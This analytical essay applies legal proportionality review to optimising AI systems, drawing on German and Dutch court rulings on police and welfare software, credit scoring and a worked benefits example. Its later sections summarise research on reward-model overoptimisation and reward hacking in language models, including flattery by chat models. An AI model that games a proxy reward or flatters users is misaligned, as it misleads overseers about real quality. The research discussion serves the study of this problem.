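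A reviewer using Alexy's formula could take a similar precaution by setting R₁ to 1 whenever the operator could have tested for a harm but did not. This would depart from Alexy's original formula, but it fits the epistemic law, which requires certainty from the side that wants to interfere.

### Balancing in AI risk assessment

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, but does not explain how to combine them. Gasiola and colleagues object that the obvious method, multiplying each harm's probability by its severity and adding up the results, can make a catastrophic but unlikely harm look minor. A harm with a severity of 1,000 and a probability of 0.1% gets the same score as a certain harm with a severity of 1. The weight formula multiplies severity by the reliability of the evidence, so it can similarly understate a serious harm when the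 evidence is poor.

The EU AI Act arguably considers the severity of a harm before its probability. It prohibits the police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, even where a particular deployment is unlikely to cause harm. Probability is considered later, for instance when a company argues that its system poses no significant risk even though the Act lists that kind of use as high-risk.

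On this reading, the Act involves two balancing steps. Lawmakers first weigh the harm to rights against the system's purpose, then weigh the remaining risk against the burden of regulating it. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace but allows it for medical or safety reasons. The technology interferes with workers' rights either way, but a medical or safety purpose can justify a less strict classification.

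Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, apply Alexy's formula directly to the Act. They criticise the Act for assigning risk levels to broad areas of use, and propose assessing concrete scenarios instead. Under their method, which comes from climate change research, an assessor looks at the source of the danger, who or what is exposed, how vulnerable they are, and which safeguards already exist. The same system could then face different rules in different settings.

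The assessor next checks whether the rules for a given risk level are proportionate, by dividing how much those rules interfere with the system's purpose by the importance of the right that the system endangers. For software that sorts people by their biometric traits, the purpose might be public safety and the right might be privacy. Novelli and colleagues score the interference as 1 for the rules on minimal-risk systems, 2 for limited-risk, 4 for high-risk, and 16 for a ban. They score the importance of protecting the right as light (1), moderate (2), severe (4) or major (16).

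Under this test, a result between 1 and 4 is acceptable. Below 1 the rules are too weak, and above 4 they are too strict. Alexy would reject anything above 1. The wider range comes from a British safety principle, under which a company must keep reducing a risk until the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

If the abstract weights are equal and protecting privacy is of severe importance, the limited-risk rules score 2/4 = 0.5 and are too weak. The high-risk rules score 4/4 = 1 and a ban scores 16/4 = 4, so both are acceptable, and the method gives no basis for choosing between the high-risk safeguards and a ban. Novelli and colleagues accept that nobody can set binding numbers for fundamental rights in advance, and say that assessors could compare the values without numbers.

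Their test, like that of Mougán and colleagues, applies to the regulation, whereas a proportionality review of an optimising system would apply to the operator's decision. To review the system itself, an assessor would have to invert the fraction, dividing the harm to people's rights by the gain from the system.

Whether the review tests the regulation or the AI system matters most when the evidence is uncertain. Novelli and colleagues leave reliability out to keep the explanation simple. If they included it and the evidence of the privacy risk were only plausible, a ban would score 16 / (4 × 1/2) = 8 and become too strict. Doubt about the danger would then protect the AI system from regulation, whereas doubt about the system's benefits would count against it if the review tested the system itself. An assessor who uses this model for an optimising system therefore has to reverse it first,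 so that it tests the system rather than the regulation. Otherwise, the people affected will have to prove the danger.

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a qualitative method. The assessor divides a general scenario, such as AI in law enforcement, into specific ones, such as facial recognition or the evaluation of evidence. The assessor then uses proportionality to decide which right takes priority in each, and can revise the conclusion when new facts come in. An assessor might decide, for instance, that privacy normally outweighs the search for benefit errors, but make an exception for claimants who ask for a check. With this method, the assessor doesn't have to decide whether a serious interference should score 3 or 4, but still has to defend each priority. The paper leaves two things to future work,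 the formal model and the algorithms for applying it.

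## Two rulings that turned on balancing

Two European courts have ruled against laws on automated systems at the balancing stage, after accepting most of the state's arguments on aim, suitability and necessity. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2023 on software that searches police records, and the Hague District Court in 2020 on software that looked for welfare fraud. Neither court used numbers like those in Alexy's weight formula, but both explained in detail why the law failed. Both laws let the state search people's records, so applying the rulings to a system that maximises a stated measure is an inference.

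### Police records in Hesse and Hamburg

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis program from the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The program connects separate police databases so officers can search them together and look for links between people, places and objects. Hesse passed a law to authorise this in 2018. Hamburg passed a nearly identical law in 2019, but its police had not used it by the time of the ruling.

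According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA, and the police used it in around 14,000 cases a year. They used it to avert a danger in about 2,000 of these cases and to prevent serious crimes in the other 12,000. The law let them use it to prevent serious crimes without identifying a particular danger. The judges reviewed only this crime-prevention power, because the complainants had not made an adequate case against the rest of the law.

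The databases include police case files on crimes and traffic accidents, which name witnesses and people who reported something. Hesse's interior ministry told the court that nobody in those files was "uninvolved" in the police sense.

The judges dealt with the first three stages in a few sentences. They found the aim legitimate, because the software could reveal signs of serious crime that officers might otherwise miss in their own data, and they found the software suitable for that aim. They also found it necessary, because no less intrusive method could produce the same intelligence equally well. Software of this kind will nearly always pass this strict reading of necessity, since any manual search finds less. The judges could have asked at this stage whether a narrower version of the software would do, such as one that left out witnesses, but they considered such limits only under balancing.

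### What human limits had protected

German law restricts how the police reuse data. Officers may generally reuse it for the same task and to protect the same interests. If they want to use it for a new purpose, the court asks whether that purpose is important enough to justify collecting the data again by equally intrusive means.

As the judges pointed out, courts developed these rules when people did most of the reading, and officers had time to connect only a limited number of records. The Hesse and Hamburg laws were meant to overcome that limit. The judges considered this a legitimate aim, because it makes the police more effective. But the limit had also protected people, because without it the police could build profiles of someone's movements, habits and relationships that nobody could assemble by hand. The judges therefore treated the analysis as a separate interference, which needs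 its own justification even if the police collected every record lawfully.

Suppose police records show that a woman witnessed a car crash, complained about a noisy neighbour and later lent her car to a cousin suspected of robbery. A detective working on the robbery would probably never read the first two records. Software can combine all three in seconds and flag her as a possible associate of the cousin, and the police might then investigate her.

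The same reasoning would apply to many optimising systems. A rule written for human staff may work only because staff have limited time. If a benefits office lets caseworkers look at any applicant's file, they will open a few dozen a week, but a model with the same permission can read every file every night. An operator therefore can't justify the model merely by showing that caseworkers already had the same permission.

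### How severe is the interference?

The German judges held that the severity of the interference depends mainly on the data the police may use and the methods they may apply to it. The interference is more severe when the police use more data, especially about people who gave no cause for suspicion. For example, a request for the phone data from one radio cell can return around 100,000 pieces of data.

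The least intrusive method is a simple check, in which an officer enters a known detail and the software looks for a match. The interference is more serious if the search starts from no known fact and the software looks for statistical oddities. Software that only identifies dangerous places is generally less intrusive than software that produces information about particular people, and software that rates the danger a person poses is especially intrusive. A high error rate, a risk of discrimination and difficulty in checking the software's reasoning all make the interference more serious. The interference is less serious if the software discards non-matches within seconds and the police take no further action, which also counted in the police's favour in the Cardiff facial recognition case.

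The judges then matched the severity to the reasons the police need:

| Severity | When the police may use the analysis |
|---|---|
| Serious | There is an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life or liberty |
| Less serious | There is an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or the aim is to protect a particularly weighty interest on weaker grounds |
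| No more revealing than slow manual work, or limited to places | The ordinary rules on reusing data may be enough |

An identifiable danger requires specific facts, not just general experience that such crimes occur. The police must at least know what kind of incident could happen within a foreseeable time, and who is likely to be involved.

Suppose the police want to stop a series of burglaries. If an officer checks a number plate seen near two of the houses against the force's own records, the interference is slight and the ordinary rules may suffice. If the software searches every record for people whose habits resemble those of burglars, the interference is serious, and protecting property would probably not justify it. The aim is the same in both cases, so reviewers who approved "preventing burglary" once and for all would miss the difference.

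The Hesse and Hamburg laws put almost no limits on data or methods, so the judges held that the laws had to require an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest. Neither law did, and this was enough to make the power to use the data to prevent crimes unconstitutional.

### Judging what the law allows

Both governments argued that their police did much less than the laws allowed, and that the technology could not yet do everything the complainants feared. The judges replied that the severity of the interference depends on what the law permits. Hamburg had tried to rule out more intrusive uses by replacing the word "analysis" with "interpretation", but the judges saw no significant difference between the two.

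This rule is useful for AI systems because their abilities can change quickly. If a reviewer considered only what a system does today, an operator could get approval for a weak version and later install a much stronger one. Judging what is permitted instead could lead the reviewer to reject a harmless system because of a use nobody intends, but an operator can usually avoid that by binding itself to written limits.

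Hesse's police did have informal limits. They first asked whether a serious crime had probably been committed, then whether similar crimes were likely to follow. The judges thought this could be a starting point for a narrower law. In practice, however, the police assumed that certain kinds of crime would always continue, without examining the individual case. They also treated all the data on the platform as suitable for every search.

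The judges accepted in one sentence that the software as a whole was suitable, but under balancing they asked whether each dataset was suitable too. They objected that using a dataset is disproportionate if it cannot serve the purpose of the particular search. A reviewer could also assess each dataset that an optimising system uses. A model that detects benefit errors may be suitable overall even if half of its data adds nothing to its accuracy, and using that half still interferes with privacy.

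### Self-learning systems and the legislature's choices

The wording of both laws was broad enough to allow self-learning systems. The judges worried that such systems can refine the profiles written by experienced officers or create new ones, and that it becomes harder to check how they reached a result. Citing the CJEU's passenger-data ruling, the judges warned that the state could lose the ability to oversee the technology. They were also concerned about discrimination and, if the software came from a private company or a foreign state, about the risk of third parties manipulating or accessing the data unnoticed.

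The judges allowed the police to use self-learning systems with special procedural safeguards, except to analyse data before there is an identifiable danger. A legislature that wants to permit such early analysis must explicitly exclude self-learning systems from it. The judges added that software with fixed rules can also be too complex for its users to follow, so it may need safeguards as well.

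The legislature can therefore either give the police powerful software and restrict its use to identifiable dangers to the most important interests, or let them act earlier with less data and simpler methods. It could limit the data to the force's own records, exclude biometric data, make officers add files by hand, or allow searches only for specific terms. The judges left open whether a legislature that restricts use to such dangers must also limit data and methods.

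The legislature must set the basic limits itself, but it may leave technical details to the authorities if they document and publish their rules. The judges' reason was that people rarely find out that the police have analysed their data, so they rarely sue, and courts get few chances to correct a vague rule.

Hamburg's provision became void, but Hesse could keep using its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under strict conditions. The police had to suspect a particularly serious crime and expect similar crimes that would endanger people's lives or the security of the state. They also had to explain in writing why the data was suitable, and leave out information from phone taps, undercover officers and similarly intrusive sources.

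### New police laws since 2023

The ruling led to more laws of this kind. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of new federal and state laws, two of which already faced constitutional complaints by September 2026. Bäuerle notes that in nearly three dozen earlier decisions on the information powers of security agencies, the court had likewise demanded improvements without rejecting the method outright.

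Critics say the new laws make poor use of the court's guidance. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, cannot see why legislatures have done so little to make the interference less severe, especially through their choice of databases. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that the police already interfere seriously with people's rights when they merge data on suspects, victims and witnesses into a permanent pool, before running any search. Botta considers the new powers unconstitutional because they come without time limits or thresholds for storing that data.

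Rohrbach (2026) writes in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that drafts for the federal criminal police and the Federal Police have similar gaps. They do not stop officers from searching an entire body of data for one relevant item, and they leave questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered. Pfeffer (2026) adds in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that such tools will usually count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and that many constitutional limits are still unclear.

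The German court set out clearly what makes an interference severe but left legislatures a lot of freedom. If they write broad laws again, somebody has to bring another case. That is harder when little is known about the software, and *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht* (Nicklas, 2026) warns that parliaments cannot hold governments to account for systems they know too little about. In the Dutch case, the judges also knew too little about the system.

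### The Dutch welfare-fraud system

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour laws. Municipalities, the tax authority and other bodies could ask the social affairs minister to combine their data on the residents of an area. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing and property. The software compared the files and gave points for each warning sign, with more points for less likely signs. If the total passed a threshold, analysts at the labour inspectorate examined the case and decided whether to issue a risk report, which marked the person as worth investigating.

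Civil rights organisations challenged the SyRI legislation, and The Hague District Court tested it against the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the court did not decide whether the law was clear enough to meet the legality requirement, because it found that the law breached Article 8 on other grounds.

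Nobody disputed the aim, and the court accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing social need, given the state's estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants argued that SyRI's projects had produced no results. The judges replied that the state did not have to establish the system's effectiveness in advance and that SyRI was not unsuitable for its purpose, which is close to the weak reading of suitability.

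The claimants also proposed stricter checks on initial applications as an alternative. The judges said the claimants had not shown that this would achieve enough of the aim to make SyRI unnecessary. That is a lot to ask of people who could not see how SyRI worked or which cases it was designed to catch. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls the court's acceptance of a pressing social need somewhat disappointing, but notes that the Convention gives states some latitude here.

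### What the state kept secret

The state refused to reveal the risk model, its warning signs or the data used in any particular project, saying that people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. It told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree and compared existing facts, and that it did not use deep learning or try to predict who would commit an offence.

The judges could not check this, because the state gave them no objectively verifiable information either. They were willing to assume that SyRI did not currently use deep learning or data mining, but they noted that the law allowed both. The state offered some examples of warning signs, such as a person renting several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registering several vehicles within a short time. It did not explain what evidence connected such signs with fraud, and the judges could not see how anyone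 had tested the model.

The model's secrecy affected the balancing. The state had used SyRI only in what it considered problem districts, and the claimants said this stigmatised residents. The judges did not think the choice of districts was necessarily disproportionate. But they saw a risk that the model would pick out people because of low income or an immigrant background, and without access to the model they could not tell whether the state had dealt with that risk. Analysts checked for errors before issuing a risk report, but the state kept their method secret too.

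Secrecy also made it hard for people to defend themselves. The state could keep a risk report for up to two years and give it to the police or prosecutors on request, without telling the person concerned. If the system processed someone's data but produced no report, that person could not find out whether the processing was justified.

The judges also objected to the amount of data SyRI could use. They found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that it could not use. Each participating body decided whether its own data was necessary, but no independent body reviewed the combined dataset before a project began. The committee that advised the minister consisted of organisations with an interest in fighting fraud.

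The court concluded that the law was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and did not strike a fair balance. It declared the SyRI provisions not binding. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

### Weighing a harm nobody can inspect

The Hague judges could not rule out that SyRI discriminated, and they held this against the state without finding that it had discriminated against anyone. Alexy's formula, read literally, would have let the state benefit from withholding the evidence. The court came closer to treating a harm as certain when the operator could have tested for it but did not.

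The German judges treated opacity as one factor that makes an interference more severe, because nobody can correct an error they cannot find. Under their approach, a system that is hard to check can still pass if the danger it addresses is great enough. Under the Dutch approach, a reviewer who can't see the harm cannot complete the balancing, however important the aim, unless other safeguards make up for the secrecy.

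A state could lose on this basis even if its model were harmless. This seems fair when the state could have shown the model to somebody, as the Dutch state could. The right outcome is less clear when the operator has nothing to reveal because it does not understand its own model. But a reviewer can sometimes measure the harm without understanding the model. Amsterdam, for example, discovered the bias in its welfare model by running it on past applications. If an operator allows tests like this, a reviewer can at least weigh the errors they reveal.

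The Dutch state's concern about evasion was also reasonable, because a fraudster who knew that it looked for people with several garages could rent them under other names. The judges accepted that safeguards other than disclosure might be enough and rejected the claimants' request to see the model. They did not specify those safeguards, but their criticisms suggest an independent review before each project and a way for people to learn that they were the subject of a report. An independent body could also inspect the model in confidence, which would give it the information needed for balancing without helping fraudsters avoid detection.

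### Trade secrets and credit scores

Another reason companies often give for secrecy is that competitors could copy their models. The CJEU ruled on this in 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check. She asked how the agency had assessed her.

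The case concerned her right to an explanation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, so the court did not review whether credit scoring itself was proportionate. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. In Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company must explain the procedure and principles it applied but need not hand over the algorithm.

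A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025). The court or authority, rather than the company, then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's rights, as Stibbe's *CJEU confirms “right of explanation”* explains. A similar procedure would have helped in the SyRI case, where the judges had to weigh the competing interests without seeing the model.

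On 21 October 2026, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, considered four cases against SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau, about how much a company has to explain. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and a court in Dresden must rehear the cases, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) also reports. But the written reasons, described in Rijo's *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (2026), favour the company less than the result does.

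As Rijo reports, SCHUFA owes a customer an explanation when its score determined a lender's or retailer's decision. It must show what rating it gave each kind of data and how much each counted towards the result. It cannot refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret. LG Bayreuth (2025), a Bavarian regional court, had taken a similar view of trade secrets the year before. Suppose a woman has never missed a payment but applied for four credit cards last year. She could learn from such an explanation that the applications outweighed her clean record, and she could reply that she was only comparing offers.

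To get the explanation, however, a consumer has to prove that the score was decisive. The Federal Court of Justice found that six higher regional courts had demanded too much proof of this, but it is still hard to prove in practice. The appeal court in OLG Nürnberg (2025) pointed out that neither the consumer nor the credit bureau can see how the bureau's customers make their decisions. The judges also doubted whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. The claimants will have to rewrite two of their requests, which were too vague.

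Even a full explanation would cover only one person's score. The woman with four credit cards could not learn from it whether the model makes more mistakes about immigrants, or how many reliable borrowers it turns away. A reviewer needs those figures to balance the lender's gain against the harm to everyone affected. The operator would have to test the model on everyone it scores and show the reviewer the results, even if it never published them.

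## How hard should the system optimise?

An operator can usually choose how hard a system optimises. A benefits agency with a risk score, for example, can investigate the thousand claimants who score highest, the top five thousand, or everyone. A reviewer who approves the system as a whole may miss that most of the harm comes from investigating the lowest-scoring claimants, which is also the least productive part of the search. The reviewer can avoid this by asking whether each increase in optimisation brings enough extra gain to justify the extra harm.

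### What the last step adds

Aharon Barak treats balancing as a comparison of this kind. Columbia Law School's *Justice Barak, Former President of Israeli Supreme Court, Addresses Human Rights* describes a lecture in which he said that a judge must weigh a law's "marginal benefit" to the nation against its "marginal damage" to rights.

Barak applied this in *Beit Sourik Village Council v. Government of Israel*, a 2004 judgment on the barrier that Israel was building in the West Bank to keep out attackers. The army wanted one stretch to go round a mountain, Jebel Muktam, so that its troops would hold the high ground. This would have cut more than 13,000 farmers off from land and trees they depended on for their living. Reserve officers proposed a route that did much less harm, but the military commander thought it less secure. The judges deferred to the commander on security, so they held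 that the army's route served its aim and that no less harmful route served it equally well. They still annulled the orders at the balancing stage, because the extra security was "minute" compared with the extra harm.

The judgment also allows a court to compare a measure's total benefit with its total harm, but the judges did not decide the case by asking whether Israel would be better off with the army's route than with no fence at all. The army might well have won that comparison.

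People who compare marginal benefits and harms can still disagree. Barak (2012), in *Proportionality stricto sensu (balancing)*, describes a case about a law that barred the spouses of Israeli citizens from entering Israel if they lived in the occupied territories. Officials had previously examined each spouse individually. Five of the eleven judges thought that the additional security did not justify the additional harm to human dignity, five thought that it did, and the eleventh held that the law failed at the necessity stage.

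In these cases the court compared two options. An optimising system offers a series of them, and applying the comparison to every step in the series is an extension of Barak's argument. Number the settings in order of increasing pressure, and let g(k) be the gain and h(k) the harm at setting k. If one unit of gain can justify r units of harm, the step up to setting k passes when

h(k) − h(k−1) ≤ r × [g(k) − g(k−1)].

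### Finding 2,000 overpayments

Suppose a benefits agency has 100,000 claimants and has overpaid 2,000 of them (the figures are invented). It ranks all claimants by risk score and investigates them in order, starting with the highest scores. An investigation counts as needless if it finds no overpayment.

| Claimants investigated | Overpayments found | Needless investigations | Needless investigations per case found | Needless investigations per added case |
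|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 20,000 | 1,600 | 18,400 | 11.5 | 24 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 98,000 | 49 | 199 |

The last column measures each step separately. Increasing investigations from 5,000 to 20,000 finds 600 more overpayments and adds 14,400 needless investigations, or 24 for each additional overpayment found.

Suppose a reviewer decides that finding one overpayment justifies up to 12 needless investigations. Investigating 20,000 people meets that limit on average, with 11.5 needless investigations per overpayment found, but only because the first 5,000 investigations were so productive. The next 15,000 involve 24 needless investigations per overpayment, twice the limit, so the agency has to stop at 5,000.

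At 5,000 investigations, the agency finds 1,000 cases, which would justify 12,000 needless investigations, and it carries out only 4,000. At 20,000, it finds 1,600 cases, which would justify 19,200 needless investigations, and it carries out 18,400. Increasing from 5,000 to 20,000 investigations would therefore eliminate nearly all the benefit the agency had gained over doing nothing.

The limit is also fairly insensitive to the reviewer's value judgement. Any reviewer who would accept between 5.7 and 24 needless investigations per case would stop the agency at 5,000. With Alexy's weight formula, by contrast, changing one rating by one step can reverse the result. The necessity test could not have set a limit here, because each higher setting finds more overpayments but also does more harm, so no setting is dominated by another.

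The answer depends on which steps the reviewer compares. If the agency offered only a choice between no investigations and 20,000, then 20,000 would pass, with 11.5 needless investigations per overpayment found. The reviewer therefore has to insist on intermediate settings. Smaller steps can also raise the limit. If the 3,000 people ranked just below the top 5,000 included 240 of the overpayments, investigating them would also mean 11.5 needless investigations per overpayment found, and the agency could investigate up to 8,000 people.

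Some harm is the same at every setting. The model reads the records of all 100,000 claimants even if the agency investigates only 1,000, so comparing settings leaves out that loss of privacy. The reviewer therefore has to check the total harm as well. At 5,000 investigations, the system would still pass if reading everybody's records did no more harm than 8,000 needless investigations.

The agency can also vary what it does to people. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court required stronger reasons for more severe kinds of data analysis. Similarly, the agency could reserve home visits for the people with the highest scores and telephone the next 15,000. If a call did a quarter of the harm of an investigation and found as many overpayments, the harm from that step would fall from 24 to 6 and the step would pass.

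Applied strictly, the formula requires the agency to choose the setting with the greatest net benefit. Courts require less. *Beit Sourik* recognises a "zone of proportionality" within which the authorities may choose, and judges object only when a small sacrifice would avoid a great deal of harm. A judge taking that approach would reject 20,000 investigations, but would probably accept 6,000 when the formula gave 5,000.

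### When a higher score makes things worse

In the benefits example, a wider search always finds more overpayments. With many AI systems, though, optimising harder for a proxy eventually makes the system do worse on the real goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in language models.

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which is a proxy for human judgement. It learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict how much people would like a new answer. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters. They treated its scores as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models on those comparisons and optimised language models against the smaller models.

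They used two methods. Under best-of-n, the system writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means more pressure. Under reinforcement learning, the system's weights change step by step so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. To measure how far a system had moved from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability after optimisation, then

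KL = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)].

This is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is about log n − (n − 1)/n.

The true reward first rose, then peaked and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. They settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

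The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The true reward then peaks at 1, when the system chooses among about 150 answers. Choosing among six already gives 0.75, so the next 140 or so add only a third as much as the first six. With 22,000 answers, the reward has fallen back to 0.75, the same as with six.

A step past the peak fails the proportionality test at the suitability stage because it raises the score but sets back the aim. A reviewer can therefore reject it without deciding how much any right is worth. Before the peak, each step still brings some gain, which the reviewer has to balance against the added harm. As long as more pressure does not reduce the harm, balancing sets the limit no later than the peak, and possibly much earlier.

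The peak in true reward depended mainly on the proxy reward model. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Making the optimised language model five times larger hardly changed the divergence at which the true reward peaked.

Random error in the proxy explains part of the pattern. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. An optimiser that looks for high scores will partly select lucky errors, and the expected true gain is only a fraction of the gain in score:

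Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(noise)].

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. A reviewer should therefore expect an operator's own score to overstate the benefit even before the peak. But the true reward would keep rising with noise of this kind, so the noise alone cannot explain why it falls after the peak. Another likely cause is that strong optimisation produces answers unlike any the reward model learned from, and the model's errors on those answers can be much larger.

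Some training methods adjust a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods over-optimise too, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them well. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts simple grid-based test environments for language models. It concludes that exploiting a flawed objective is a structural result of optimising proxies with capable models, and it cites flattery by OpenAI's chat models in 2025 as a sign that existing remedies had not been enough.

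### Stopping early

The simplest way to limit the pressure is to stop training, or stop adding candidates, before the true reward falls, but that point is hard to detect. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they could measure what they had defined as the true reward. An ordinary developer sees only the proxy score, which keeps improving even as the true reward falls.

The developer therefore needs a second measure that the system does not optimise, such as fresh human ratings of a random sample of answers at each stage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) likewise argues that reliable improvement depends on keeping evidence of quality independent of the score. For a benefits model, the agency could have experienced investigators examine a random sample of cases at each setting without seeing the risk scores. Without such evidence, an operator cannot show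 whether the system has passed the peak, and a reviewer who puts the burden of proof on the operator should not accept the claimed gain from the latest step.

### Penalties for moving away from a reference model

Developers can also subtract a penalty from the score as the system moves away from a reference model, which is usually the model before optimisation. The system then maximises

average proxy score − (1/b) × KL,

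where a larger b means a weaker penalty. The best policy under this rule multiplies each answer's original probability by e raised to b times its score, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose two answers were equally likely at first and score 1 and 2. If b is 1, the system gives the better-scoring answer 73% of the time. If b is 3, it does so 95% of the time. The developer can thus adjust the pressure gradually.

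In the 2022 experiments, this penalty worked no better than stopping training early. Systems trained with and without it had the same true reward at any given divergence. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, but it also left a larger gap between the proxy score and the true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If the result holds, a developer who adds a penalty still has to choose a stopping point, and the proxy is no more reliable than before.

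A model's behaviour can also change dangerously while the KL divergence stays small, because the divergence is an average. Suppose the original model gives a certain answer once in a million times, and the proxy wrongly gives that answer an enormous score. Raising its frequency to once in a hundred makes it 10,000 times more common, but produces a divergence of only about 0.08. Choosing the better of two ordinary answers is harmless and produces a divergence of 0.19, so a limit that allows it would also allow the dangerous change.

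No single limit suits every method, either. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a regulator who set one cap for both would restrict them very differently. Wahi compares optimising a language model by changing its weights, by selecting among its outputs and by revising its persistent prompts. The behaviour each method favours depends on where the scoring flaw lies, so a defence that works for one may not work for another.

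Tightening a limit can change which mistakes a system makes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that models that were smaller or had a tighter KL budget relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Several methods from 2026 try to restrict optimisation where the proxy is least trustworthy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that best-of-n fails when a reward model is accurate only on typical answers. Its method lowers each answer's score according to how unusual or uncertain the answer is. Familiar answers keep most of their score, while an unusual answer with a high score would lose much of its advantage, provided the system recognises that it is unusual.

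In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict the training updates instead. They found that when a model learned to exploit shortcuts, its weights changed direction much more than in clean training runs, so they allowed updates only in directions seen in clean runs. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, this delayed the shortcuts and better preserved the model's performance. The delay is useful if the developer stops training in time, but it does not make unlimited training safe.

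None of these limits can fix a bad objective. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that reducing optimisation pressure does not repair an unreliable reward signal, and that adjusting the signal is not enough if the pressure is excessive. For example, if the American hospitals that chose patients by predicted cost had followed the score less closely, the score would still have measured spending instead of illness.

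### How much pressure the data can support

The right limit on optimisation should depend on how much the developer knows about what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) work out this relationship for preference data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They ask how much a system can improve if its reward model learns from M comparisons and the system may diverge from the original model by at most K.

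In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. Whatever method the developer uses, the average improvement is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The ceiling is the smaller of the two terms. The first reflects how far the system may move, and the second how much the developer has learned, since M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest. The logarithm appears because the best of many normally distributed values rises very slowly as their number grows.

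Allowing more divergence raises the ceiling until K reaches roughly log(pM). Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K at about that level and warn that a larger K risks over-optimisation. A developer who follows this rule can justify more optimisation pressure only by collecting more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data only about doubles the recommended divergence. The achievable improvement grows with the square root of the divergence, so it rises by about 40%.

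Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the humans and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data M, they looked for the best-of-n setting with the highest true reward. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so these results support the finding of sharply diminishing returns more strongly than the exact formula. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

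Alexy's epistemic law of balancing has a similar structure, requiring better evidence for more serious interference. Here, a developer needs more evidence about what people value the more it wants to optimise. However, the formula covers only the gain. A benefits agency's comparison data might accurately show which letters its staff prefer without showing how those letters affect their recipients.

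### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system called a quantiliser, which is designed to optimise only partially. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantiliser starts from a baseline distribution of actions, such as the actions a human might take and how likely each is. It ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their baseline probabilities. With q = 0.1, for example, it picks from the top 10%. With q = 1 it imitates the baseline, and as q approaches zero it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action.

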